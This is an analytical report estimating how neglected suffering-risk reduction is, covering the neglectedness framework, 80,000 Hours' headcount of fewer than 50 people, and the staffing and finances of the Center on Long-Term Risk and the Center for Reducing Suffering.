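# Estimating how neglected suffering-risk reduction is

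## Suffering risks and how neglectedness is measured

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The usual phrase for that scale, "cosmically significant amounts", comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that researches s-risks from advanced AI. *S-risks*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, describes the scale more plainly as vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers with social impact. The worry is partly that the future may hold far more beings than the present, perhaps spread across space and perhaps including digital minds (AI systems or simulations that can have experiences). It is also that whoever controls the technology of that future may be cruel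 or indifferent.

People who want to reduce these risks often argue that almost nobody works on them, so one more researcher or dollar would make an unusually large difference. Checking that claim requires a count of the people and money already involved, a rule for who belongs in the count, and a way to estimate the value of one more person from it.

How many people count as working on suffering risks depends partly on the definition. From here on, this report defines them broadly, as risks of vastly more suffering than Earth has seen. Some writers also require that the suffering be large compared with all other expected future suffering. Others, as 80,000 Hours notes, use the term for outcomes so bad that human extinction would be better. The narrower the definition, the fewer people in neighbouring fields can plausibly say they work on these risks.

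### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

Most of the literature follows *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) in sorting s-risks by how the suffering would come about. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small donor-funded organisation, published the typology.

*Agential* s-risks come from agents who want to do harm. For example, one side in an escalating war between technologically advanced powers might threaten to cause enormous suffering unless the other yields, and then carry out the threat.

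*Incidental* s-risks come from agents who want something other than suffering but accept it as a side effect. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of minds to predict how people behave, and those minds might be able to suffer.

*Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth endure hunger, disease and predation, and the same might be true on many other planets. If humans carried wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the animals' suffering there as an incidental s-risk. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

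People often use factory farming to illustrate incidental s-risks, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because the suffering would have to exceed the present total by several orders of magnitude. Campaigning for better conditions on today's farms is therefore not in itself work on s-risks, though it may make a future s-risk less likely.

### Three ratios and their product

The argument from neglectedness belongs to a framework that began at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version, worked out with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The quantity of interest is the good done by one extra person or one extra dollar, known as the marginal value. Nobody can observe it directly for a problem like this one, so the framework splits it into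 three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three factors are *scale*, *tractability* (which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability") and *neglectedness*. The middle terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the equation is true by definition for any problem that already has some resources, and all the uncertainty is in the estimates people use.

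Neglectedness, the third ratio, is the easiest of the three to calculate. If R people work on a problem, each extra person increases resources by a fraction 1/R, which is 5% if R is 20 and 0.1% if R is 1,000.

That arithmetic alone does not show that the next person matters less in a bigger field, because tractability might rise as the field grows and cancel the effect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard. Each hired worker hauls away about as much as the last, so the value of the next worker does not depend on how many are already there and cannot be estimated from a headcount.

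The assumption of logarithmic returns makes headcounts informative. If the good that R people achieve is u(R) = k ln R, where k is a constant that depends on the problem, then one more person adds approximately k/R, the slope of the curve. The next person therefore adds about half as much at 40 people as at 20. Doubling the field always adds k ln 2, whether it grows from 20 people to 40 or from 20,000 to 40,000. Tractability is thus constant along this curve, and marginal value changes only through the factor 1/R.

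The approximation is accurate only when the addition is small relative to R. The exact gain from one more person is k ln(1 + 1/R). At R = 20, this is 0.049k, and the approximation gives 0.050k. At R = 1, the exact gain is 0.69k, but the approximation gives k. At R = 0, the formula can't be used because the percentage increase is infinite.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns by modelling a field as a collection of separate problems. The model assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose people solve the easiest problems first. The problems that take about a hundred days each are about as numerous and valuable as those that take about ten, but solving them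 all takes ten times as much work. So each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same benefit. The result is much the same if people start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel, returns fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that a logarithm would give. With 200 such problems the factor is 1.9.

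He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. The main reason for caution about applying it to s-risk research is that this research began only in the last decade or so.

The logarithm also explains why neglectedness gets so much attention. Suppose one doubling of resources solves an expected 10% of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, to get as far, while one ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling. The Forum post concludes that most problems worth considering are within a factor of 100 of each other on tractability, whereas neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million on the 80,000 Hours rubric. If that is right, someone who counts the people working on each problem already has a good part of what they need to compare them. This may well not hold for s-risks,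 because the post makes an exception for problems that nobody yet knows how to attack.

### People, money and time

The 80,000 Hours rubric for neglectedness has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. The score falls by two points for each tenfold increase in resources. A problem with $1 million in annual spending, or ten full-time staff, scores 10, and one with $10 million, or a hundred staff, scores 8.

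Each row therefore pairs one full-time worker with $100,000, so the columns agree only for a field that spends about that much per worker. A field of volunteers scores as less neglected by people than by money, and the reverse is true of a field whose donors have committed more than its organisations can usefully spend. The rubric's advice is to use whichever column gives the lowest score, so a field with $100 million and a hundred staff gets 6 for its money instead of 8 for its people. That is sensible for a single score, but it doesn't tell a newcomer whether the field lacks money or people. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* points out that a field with plenty of money and little talent should not be recorded as "somewhat neglected", because it needs people.

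Headcounts also differ from full-time equivalents (FTE), which count part-time workers as fractions of a full-time worker. Ten academics who each spend a fifth of their time on s-risks count as ten people but two FTE. In a small field, a few such cases can change the total a lot.

Neglectedness also depends on the period over which resources are counted. A note in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates this with malaria. Bed nets wear out after about two years, so the value of the next net depends on how much donors spend within that window. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so the relevant figure is everything spent on the research since it started. Most s-risk work seems closer to the vaccine, because an argument about which AI designs are dangerous stays available once someone has made it. Two fields that have always had 20 researchers each are equally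 neglected by this year's count, but if one is two years old and the other is twenty, their totals are 40 and 400 person-years.

Neglectedness also depends on future effort, which a current headcount doesn't measure. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for working early and for favouring risks that might arrive early, partly because he expects more people to join later. If an s-risk could come soon, today's small field may be most of the effort it ever gets, whereas work today on a distant s-risk adds to what may be a large eventual total.

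### Oesterheld's complications

Neglectedness was a common rule of thumb by 2017, when Caspar Oesterheld described its weak points in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*. Oesterheld first distinguished at least three senses in which people used the word: that more resources would let more promising projects go ahead, that you care about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars currently go to it. Only the first is close to what a donor wants to know, and the other two matter only as proxies for it. Oesterheld expected that most people used those two in practice because they are easier to measure.

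His main objection is that the proxy is hard to translate into value, because diminishing-returns curves differ in scale and shape. A comment under the tractability post gives an example of scale. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost nothing to the chance of success, since sums that small could not cover distribution to billions of people. Increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have raised the chance a great deal.

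Returns may rise before they fall as a cause grows. Oesterheld guessed that in most causes the first $10,000 goes into prioritising, organising, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices. That passage came up again in the discussion of *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020). saulius, an animal-welfare researcher, had come to see near-total neglect as partly a drawback, because the first people to work on a cause have no mentors and no prior work to build on.

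Oesterheld also raised the question of how much effort others will make in future, the difficulty of deciding where a cause begins and ends, and the danger of counting one consideration twice. Double counting is easy with s-risks. Someone might score the problem as neglected because few people work on it, then use the same fact to score it as tractable, reasoning that the easy discoveries must still be there.

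Deciding what the estimate covers causes at least as much trouble. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to back-of-the-envelope estimates of this kind, recommends using the same boundaries for every part of the estimate and checking for relevant work that the count has missed. An s-risk estimate can easily go wrong by including all three types in the scale, even wild animals on distant planets, but counting only the people at the few groups that use the word "s-risk".

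### Which effort counts

In February 2017, a few months before Oesterheld's post, 80,000 Hours changed its rule for measuring neglectedness. It had tried to include resources that help with a problem by accident, but found this impractical. Under the new rule, it counts only resources that people intentionally allocate to solving the problem.

80,000 Hours acknowledges in its framework article that the indirect effort it leaves out of the neglectedness score can be substantial. For example, few institutes study how to prevent ageing as such, but most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research in general, which is an enormous field. 80,000 Hours accounts for that research in the solvability score. If most of the useful effort is indirect, doubling the direct effort will achieve little, so the solvability score should be lower. 80,000 Hours also allows people to count all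 effort instead, weighted by how well directed it is. Applied consistently, the two methods should give roughly the same answer.

80,000 Hours also assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, however small the field, unless someone has searched thoroughly, because somebody is usually working on even obscure problems.

For s-risks, the rule gives fewer than 50 people, by 80,000 Hours' own estimate. This counts only *dedicated work*, whose stated purpose is to reduce s-risks. It leaves out *overlapping work*, which people do for another purpose but which also reduces s-risks. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by CLR, DiGiovanni gives the example of reducing political polarisation. This arguably reduces s-risks, and plenty of people work on it because they want better government. He writes that the problem is less neglected in practice than it appears if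 the best ways to reduce s-risks coincide with what others are doing anyway.

### Effective resources

The weighted alternative suits s-risks better than the direct count, because it puts the disputed quantity in plain view. Give each kind of overlapping work a *relevance weight*: the s-risk reduction from one unit of it, as a fraction of the reduction from one unit of dedicated work. Then

effective resources = dedicated work + (overlapping work × its relevance weight), with one such term for each kind of overlapping work.

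As an invented example, suppose 20 FTE work on s-risks directly and 1,000 FTE work in a neighbouring field. At a relevance weight of 2%, the neighbouring field adds the equivalent of 20 dedicated FTE, for a total of 40. At 10%, it adds 100, for a total of 120. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value of a dedicated person is inversely proportional to the total, so counting the neighbouring field lowers the estimate of that value by a factor of two at the 2% weight and six at the 10% weight.

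| Relevance weight of the 1,000 (invented figures) | Effective FTE | Marginal value, relative to counting only the 20 | Points lost on the 80,000 Hours scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 40 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 120 | 1/6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1,020 | 1/51 | 3.4 |

The last column helps show how much these factors matter. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by four points or more, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. A sixfold correction would therefore be too small on its own to reverse a comparison in which s-risks had a comfortable lead, but it could easily decide a close one.

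The direct count gives the same result if the solvability estimate accounts for the other work on the problem. In the 10% case, one newcomer raises dedicated work by 5%, from 20 to 21, but raises the effective total by only 0.83%, from 120 to 121. Each percentage point of extra dedicated effort therefore achieves a sixth of what it would if the 20 were alone, so solvability must be divided by six. Combining the neglectedness of a field of 20 with the solvability of a problem that nobody else is working on would overstate the value of the next person by a factor of six.

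Because the relevance weight is an average, it doesn't show how contributions are distributed. A weight of 2% across 1,000 people gives 20 effective FTE whether everyone's work helps a little or 50 of them do work worth 40% as much as a dedicated researcher's and the other 950 contribute nothing. In the second case, it would be more informative to find the 50 and count them separately.

Adding in overlapping work also assumes that it uses up the opportunities a new dedicated researcher would otherwise take. Sometimes it will, but DiGiovanni also points to ways of reducing s-risks that people with other goals seem unlikely to pursue. If the new researcher works on those, which the thousand people doing overlapping work have left largely untouched, then dividing by six is too large a discount.

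## The estimate of fewer than 50 people

The published headcount of dedicated s-risk workers comes from 80,000 Hours in 2022. The claim that hardly anyone does this work dates from 2016 and did not originally include a number.

### The claim before the headcount

Althaus and Gloor called s-risk reduction "a neglected priority" in the subtitle of their 2016 essay. Their evidence was that CLR was the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. In a footnote, they said that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also put significant effort into s-risks. But they thought s-risks received only a very small portion of all the effort devoted to the long-term future.

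They wrote at more length about why people so rarely discuss these futures, and part of their explanation is psychological. People flinch from horrific possibilities, overestimate the chance of good outcomes and tend to believe what they want to be true. Thinking about vast suffering every day is demotivating and can lead to depression, whereas working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, because it protects your own life and your family's. The victims of an s-risk would probably live in the distant future and might be strange or small minds that evoke little empathy.

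Althaus and Gloor also thought that many people had not noticed how such suffering could come about. People discussing advanced AI often assumed that it would bring either utopia or extinction, and overlooked the possibility that an indifferent AI system would create suffering minds as workers or in simulations. People who do hear of such scenarios may dismiss each one as far-fetched without considering their combined probability. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%. Some prominent effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, which the two considered far too confident given how uncertain the future is.

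If this explanation is right, it strengthens the case for working on s-risks, because 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. But the essay doesn't show that the explanation is right. The psychological studies it cites are about how people judge good and bad events in general, so we can't use them to estimate how many researchers avoided s-risks out of wishful thinking and how many considered them and found them too unlikely or too hard to influence.

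The essay then argues that more research on s-risks may be very valuable, because few people have worked on them and there should be some easy discoveries left.

Max Daniel made a more qualified claim in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a 2017 talk at EA Global in Boston, where he spoke for the Foundational Research Institute (as CLR was then called). He said that s-risks were not totally neglected, because some work on AI safety and AI policy already reduced them. But he added that much of this work did so "by accident", and that few people were trying to find the interventions that would reduce s-risks most.

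Daniel gave toy examples of what those few might find. Someone might work out how to ensure that an AI system would not create simulations that could suffer, even if it escaped human control. The written version of his talk adds the example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent a long-lasting s-risk.

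Like Althaus and Gloor, Daniel counted organisations instead of people, and he knew of no other effective altruist organisation with this focus. Both the essay and the talk describe a niche with "a lot of room for others to join". So CLR had an interest in stressing how few others worked in the field, although its staff were also most likely to have heard of another group.

### Hilton's figure

In 2020, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among problems that might turn out to be as pressing as its top priorities. It based the list on suggestions from six advisers and its own research and judgement, and wrote only that s-risk research "might be particularly neglected and important". The estimate of fewer than 50 people came later, in Benjamin Hilton's profile *S-risks*, which 80,000 Hours published on 16 September 2022.

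In the body of the profile, Hilton writes that "we think" fewer than 50 people worldwide are working "explicitly" on reducing s-risks. The summary at the top gives the same number without either qualification, so anyone who quotes only the summary makes a stronger claim than Hilton makes in the body.

Hilton doesn't list the people he counted, date the count or explain how he made it. He names CRS and CLR as the key organisations but doesn't give the size of either, so readers can't work out how many people he allowed for elsewhere. A few weeks earlier, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, he had estimated that 300 people worked in AI safety, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. If his central guess for s-risks was 25, the same proportional error would give an interval of about 8 to 125, which extends well beyond 50. The error is probably smaller than that, since a field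 with two main organisations is much easier to survey. Still, 50 could be a limit for which Hilton had good evidence, or just a round number comfortably above his guess.

It is also unclear which jobs Hilton included. The profile describes current s-risk work as a mixture of research and movement-building, so someone who organises introductory courses might count alongside the researchers. Office managers and fundraisers might or might not count. Including such roles can change the total a great deal. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI safety had twice as many people in complementary roles as in direct ones. Hilton also refers to "people", not full-time equivalents, so part-timers may count in full.

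The word "explicitly" narrows the count further. One commenter on the December estimate for AI safety objected that counting only "direct" work leaves out researchers doing technically indistinguishable work. Similarly, two researchers might write nearly identical papers about how AI systems bargain with each other, but only the one who gave s-risks as the reason would count. Daniel worried in 2017 that s-risks would strike many people as too weird to support, and a researcher applying for a university job or a government grant might well share that worry. An explicit count could therefore miss people who chose their work because of s-risks but prefer not to say so.

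### The figure since 2022

Both sentences were still in the profile in October 2025. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed the profile under September 2022 in its archive of s-risk material. The profile also lacks the "Updated" label that revised profiles carry in 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive*. Its reading list includes a podcast episode from November 2023, so someone edited the page after publication, but they could have added the link without recounting. It is safest to read "fewer than 50" as an estimate for 2022.

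80,000 Hours has not published a newer estimate. In March 2024, its *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* said only that "very few people are thinking about it". In the 2026 career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* comes a little closer. It gives the number of people as "in the tens" for many AI risks other than alignment and control, but the passage doesn't name s-risks.

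80,000 Hours has changed its classification of s-risks more than its estimate of how many people work on them. The profile rates s-risks "Sometimes recommended" because they could be among the best things to work on but offer fewer high-impact opportunities than the top problems. It labels its own depth "Exploratory". *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, June 2025) placed s-risks among the "emerging priorities", a group of more speculative problems that could become critical as AI develops. They were still there in November 2026. 80,000 Hours has therefore not considered the field's size, fewer than 50 people, enough reason to make s-risks a top priority.

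The ranking didn't need a precise count either. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, 80,000 Hours explained that it had stopped using numerical weightings because they suggested misleading precision and didn't drive its views. On its current list of problems, it adds that it can't do much more than write an article or two about many of the topics. Hilton thought even the difference between 300 and 400 people in AI safety was too small to matter much to a decision.

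### What an upper bound leaves open

Estimating marginal value requires more than an upper bound, because "fewer than 50" is true of a field with five people as well as one with 49. The table below applies the logarithmic model to four possible field sizes, using the exact gain from one more person, k ln(1 + 1/R). The last column interpolates between the rows of the 80,000 Hours rubric for full-time staff.

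| People already working on s-risks | Good done by one more person | Relative to a field of 50 | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.182k | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| 15 | 0.065k | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 0.033k | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.020k | 1 | 8.6 |

Hilton's figure of fewer than 50 people is consistent with a field of 15 and with a field of just under 50. One more person does more than three times as much good in the smaller field, so a donor who needs a certain amount of good per dollar could reasonably fund s-risk research if the field had 15 people and decline if it had almost 50.

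The same difference is only about one point on the rubric. 80,000 Hours' default minimum of $1 million in spending also caps the score at 10, however few people work on s-risks. The plausible scores therefore run from 8.6 to 10, a range that could matter in a close comparison. Hilton's bound is good enough for a rough comparison of s-risks with a much larger cause.

How much the vagueness matters also depends on how much overlapping work there is. If neighbouring fields contribute the equivalent of 100 dedicated people, the effective total is 115 with 15 dedicated people and 150 with 50, so the marginal values differ by a factor of only 1.3. Staff lists can narrow the range for dedicated work, but with that much overlap, the result depends far more on the relevance weights given to the neighbouring fields.

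### Neglect and the probability of s-risks

Hilton also mentions neglect when discussing how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, and potentially vastly more than Earth has seen. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. Hilton qualifies this guess by saying that research on s-risks is "so neglected that it's hard to know".

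Few people have studied the question, so nobody should put much trust in the guess. This caveat would be just as reasonable if the true probability were negligible, and it gives no reason to revise the guess upwards. An argument like Althaus and Gloor's, that many separate scenarios add up, could give such a reason, but its strength doesn't depend on how many people work in the field.

It also doesn't follow that more research would be valuable. It would be valuable only if it could improve the estimate and a better estimate would change what somebody does. Suppose a donor thinks the chance of an s-risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and would pay for prevention only if the chance were above 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 200, so the donor pays. A study that established the lower figure would be useful because the donor could spend the money on something else. If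 the donor would have paid at either figure, the study would not change the decision.

This benefit, which economists call the value of information, is separate from the 1/R in the neglectedness ratio. 80,000 Hours recognises both, and suggests including the value of information in a problem's scale. Anyone who does this has to estimate how much people would learn from the research and who would act on it, and can't get either estimate from a headcount.

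A larger field also might not settle the probability. In August 2022, when about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI, Hilton put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%. He noted that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. Their estimates differed a hundredfold, even though the field was at least six times the size of the one he described for s-risks. S-risk researchers face the same difficulty in forecasting advanced AI, and many of their scenarios also depend on whether digital minds can suffer.

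## Staff and spending at the two specialist organisations

CLR and CRS both publish staff lists and budgets, so one can count most of the people whose job is to reduce s-risks. The result depends a good deal on whether one counts people, full-time equivalents or money, because the two organisations spend very different amounts per person.

### CLR's accounts

CLR had no expenses in 2013, its first year, because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page. In 2024 it spent £2.36 million, or about $3.1 million at $1.33 to the pound, the rate CRS used in its latest appeal. That is more than a hundred times what CLR spent in 2014.

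Spending in the years in between is harder to trace because CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity with other projects, until the end of 2021, and some of EAF's accounts combine CLR's costs with those of the other projects. CLR also says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) that it pursued many projects other than s-risk research before 2019, so even a complete record of its early spending would overstate how much went to s-risk research.

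Consistent financial figures for CLR begin with the independent charity it registered in London in July 2021. The *Center on Long-term Risk* entry on the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales lists expenditure of £1.72 million for 2022, £2.01 million for 2023 and £2.36 million for 2024. Over the same years, income fell from £3.38 million to £3.04 million and then to £2.31 million.

The audited accounts give little support to the idea that s-risk research grew by more than a third in two years, or that donors lost interest over the same period, though the register alone might suggest both. The table below combines figures from CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) and the editions for 2023 and 2024. The third row is a recalculation that excludes depreciation and losses on disposals, and counts equipment and building work in full when CLR bought them.

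| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
| Expenditure | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |
| Expenditure, counting assets when bought | £2.24m | £1.73m | £2.08m |
| Staff costs | £0.88m | £0.94m | £0.86m |
| Rent and maintenance | £0.24m | £0.44m | £0.60m |
| Average staff, with part-timers as fractions | 9 | 12.7 | 17 |

### The smaller budget of 2023

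CLR's *Transparency* page describes the 2023 budget as "significantly smaller" than the 2022 budget because of a funding shortfall, but registered expenditure rose by 17%. Both statements are correct, for reasons that have little to do with how much research CLR was doing.

CLR's statement is about plans. In December 2022 it had only about six months of money in hand, even after cutting its original 2023 budget by 30% and asking staff to accept voluntary pay cuts. Between the UK charity's *Budget* for 2022 and its *Budget* for 2023, planned gross salaries fell by a third, from £1.07 million to £718,000. The planned total fell by only 6%, from £1.95 million to £1.83 million, because CLR expected its rent to more than double and its depreciation to rise from £27,000 to £157,500. Planned spending on everything else fell by a quarter.

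The register shows that the charity spent much less on staff in its first period than it had planned. It had budgeted £1.27 million for pay, national insurance and pensions in 2022, but the accounts show £882,000 for the whole period from July 2021 to December 2022. CLR may have hired fewer people than it expected, or some staff may have stayed on EAF's payroll for longer. EAF also paid some of CLR's other costs directly, and those do not appear in the UK charity's accounts.

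The register lists that first period as 2022, although it covers almost 18 months. A longer period should make the first figure larger, so its length does not explain why spending rose afterwards. The extra months probably added little spending, because CLR's operations moved to the new charity only at the end of 2021.

The office explains much more. CLR bought £607,975 of fixed assets in the first period, nearly all of it building improvements. Accountants spread the cost of such assets over their expected years of use, so only £44,942 of depreciation counted as expenditure in that period. CLR then decided to leave the office at the end of 2024 and had to write off the remaining value quickly. This added £290,517 to expenditure in 2023 and £281,849 in 2024, although CLR had paid most of the money before 2023. If we count the full cost of the assets when CLR bought them, spending fell by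 23% between the first period and 2023, which fits CLR's own description much better.

The shortfall was also temporary. CLR had budgeted for about £2.1 million of income in 2023, including money for grants, and received £3.04 million. It spent 16% more on staff than the reduced budget allowed and still ended the year with a surplus of £1.04 million. An estimate of 2023 funding for s-risk research based on the December 2022 appeal would have been much too low.

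### Where the income came from

The fall in income is also less worrying than it looks, because the new charity began with no reserves and put £1.65 million of its first £3.38 million into building them.

Most of the early money came from related parties, the accounts' term for people and bodies with close ties to the charity. They gave £2.73 million in the first period, £1.63 million in 2023 and £0.47 million in 2024. Income from everyone else therefore rose from £0.64 million to £1.41 million and then £1.84 million. Some of that increase may be due to reclassification, because a donor can stop being a related party when a trustee leaves the board. EAF also transferred donations to CLR as it began to wind itself up in 2024. Still, these figures are not evidence that donors in general were giving up on s-risks.

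CLR ended 2024 with £2.52 million in unrestricted reserves, enough for about 20 months at its planned 2025 rate of spending. An estimate of neglectedness based on annual spending would leave out this money, although one based on income would have included some of it in the years CLR received it.

### Spending on people and premises

In 2024, CLR's expenditure rose by 17% but its staff costs fell by 9%. Premises cost about £994,000, or 42% of the total, and staff cost £857,000, or 36%. The premises figure combines rent and maintenance, the write-off of the old office, and £115,000 set aside to restore that office to its original condition.

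The median case in CLR's *Budget* for 2024 was £2.26 million, including £1.26 million for employees and £324,000 for the office. Actual spending, excluding grants from its restricted fund, was close to this at £2.22 million. But CLR spent a third less on employees than the median case allowed, and its rent and maintenance alone cost nearly twice the office budget. An estimate of s-risk work based on total spending would therefore miss the shortfall in spending on employees.

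CLR has filed its accounts at the end of October each year, ten months after the period they cover, so the 2025 figure here comes from its budget. CLR's *2025 Budget* puts planned spending at £1.50 million before depreciation and grants from the restricted fund, 23% less than the comparable 2024 figure of £1.94 million.

This cut came entirely from the move to a cheaper office. CLR expected rent and running costs to fall from £602,000 to about £148,000. It planned to spend £836,000 on pay, national insurance and pensions, only 2% less than in 2024, and it set aside £153,000 for computing and for paying online participants in its experiments. Excluding premises, planned spending was 11% higher than in 2024. The spending figure on the register rose in 2024 while staff costs were falling, and it would fall in 2025 even if CLR did slightly more work.

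CLR's *Transparency* page, last updated in October 2026, has no budget for 2026.

### How many people work at CLR

CLR first reported an average of 15 staff for July 2021 to December 2022, counting heads. A year later it gave the figure for the same period as 9, counting part-timers as fractions. The average for 2023 was 12.7 on the fractional basis, which suggests that CLR grew by about 40%. Comparing 12.7 with the earlier headcount of 15 would make it look as if CLR had shrunk.

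CLR was probably about the same size in 2022 and 2023. If the new charity employed almost nobody before December 2021, an average of 9 employees over the whole period implies about 12 in 2022. That would fit with CLR's review of 2022, which lists nine researchers who were still there in December, alongside operations and community staff. It would also fit with the account by Clifton (2023), then CLR's executive director, that three people left and two joined during 2023.

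The average of 17 employees for 2024 is harder to interpret because it may include interns and temporary staff. Staff costs per person fell from about £74,000 to £50,000, and the number of employees earning £60,000 or more fell from nine to five. CLR had ten summer fellows that year, who were two-month interns, and it mentions temporary contracts that ended late that year. If the average includes some of these people, the permanent team was smaller than 17. The Charity Commission also gives 17 employees for 2024, but CLR supplied that figure too, so it is not independent confirmation.

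CLR then lost several senior people. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left in August, and Cook continued to lead the organisation. CLR also lost community staff in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It kept its introductory course, career calls and summer fellowship but gave other community work a lower priority. It took on four summer fellows in 2025, down from ten, though it says it kept the group small so that each fellow would have good mentoring.

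In the review, CLR appealed for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and to keep a year's spending in reserve. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for experiments on AI models, one for conceptual research, and someone to coordinate its community work. If all of the $400,000 went on these three to five posts, each would cost between $80,000 and $133,000. The true figure could be lower, because the money was also meant for computing and reserves, or higher, if CLR also planned to use existing funds. Either way, an extra researcher probably costs CLR less than its average spending per person, since it already has an office and an operations team.

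CLR had asked for more in earlier years, seeking at least $750,000 in December 2022 and $770,000 in December 2023. But the size of an appeal is a poor guide to an organisation's finances, because it depends on how much the organisation hopes to grow. The $770,000, for example, was the gap between CLR's funds and a budget that included more researchers, a larger fellowship and more computing.

By November 2026, CLR's *Team* page listed nine staff. Six were researchers, two working on conceptual questions and four on experiments. The other three were Cook, a research community manager and an operations manager. CLR therefore seems to have filled at least some of the posts it advertised, including the community role. The page also listed four research affiliates and eight summer fellows for 2026.

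CLR's staff count fell by almost half in two years, from an average of 17 in 2024 to nine. The real decline is probably smaller, because the 2024 average may include short-term staff and CLR now has affiliates who do research but aren't listed as staff. The number of researchers has fallen by a third since the end of 2022, from nine to six. Only two of those nine are still researchers at CLR, and another, Cook, now runs it.

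Some people stay involved in the field after leaving the payroll. Clifton and Taylor both sit on CLR's board, as does Stefan Torges, a former director of operations. A board member might contribute only a few hours a month, which is almost nothing in FTE terms, but experienced people may still influence what the remaining staff work on.

### CRS's staff and budget

CRS is much smaller financially. It reports spending £101,866 in 2022, including £98,277 on salaries. Salaries made up 96% of its spending, compared with 36% at CLR in 2024.

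In late 2025, four people joined Magnus Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Alistair Webster at CRS, bringing the team to seven, according to its post for a fundraising week on the Effective Altruism Forum (CRS, 2025). Its annual budget had been around $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026.

One reader asked how seven people could work on such a small budget, since some organisations would spend that much on one employee. A co-founder of CRS replied that many of the seven were part-time, so the total was about five full-time equivalents. The co-founder did not need a regular salary, and CRS's pay was generally moderate.

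The figures for 2026 are plans, and they do not fully agree. CRS had $75,000 in reserve and a planned budget of $200,000, which would leave a gap of $125,000, but it put the gap at $150,000 or more. The difference may be a safety margin, since CRS described both the budget and the gap as minimums. Its own *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a higher target of $200,000. According to that appeal, this would support the equivalent of three full-time staff, while $100,000 would let CRS keep its key people.

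The figures of five FTE in one document and three in the other can both be right if some people work for little or no pay. The unpaid co-founder could account for up to one FTE of the difference. CRS might cover the rest from its reserves, or by paying several people less than a full salary. If it raised only $100,000, the team could well be smaller than the seven people it announced. CRS depends entirely on individual donors, although it was considering applying for outside grants.

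### Comparing the two organisations

CLR is larger than CRS, but the gap is much wider in budget than in staff. CLR's 2025 budget was about $2 million, ten times what CRS planned to spend in 2026. CLR had nine staff in November 2026, while CRS had seven a year earlier, equivalent to five full-time staff. If all nine CLR staff work full time, CRS accounts for about 36% of the two organisations' combined working time and 9% of their combined budget.

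Most of the difference in spending per person between CLR and CRS comes from costs other than pay. In 2024, CLR spent about $174,000 for each of its 17 staff, not counting grants. CRS plans to spend $40,000 per FTE in 2026. Without premises, which were unusually expensive that year, CLR's figure was $96,000 per person. Its staff costs alone were $67,000 per person.

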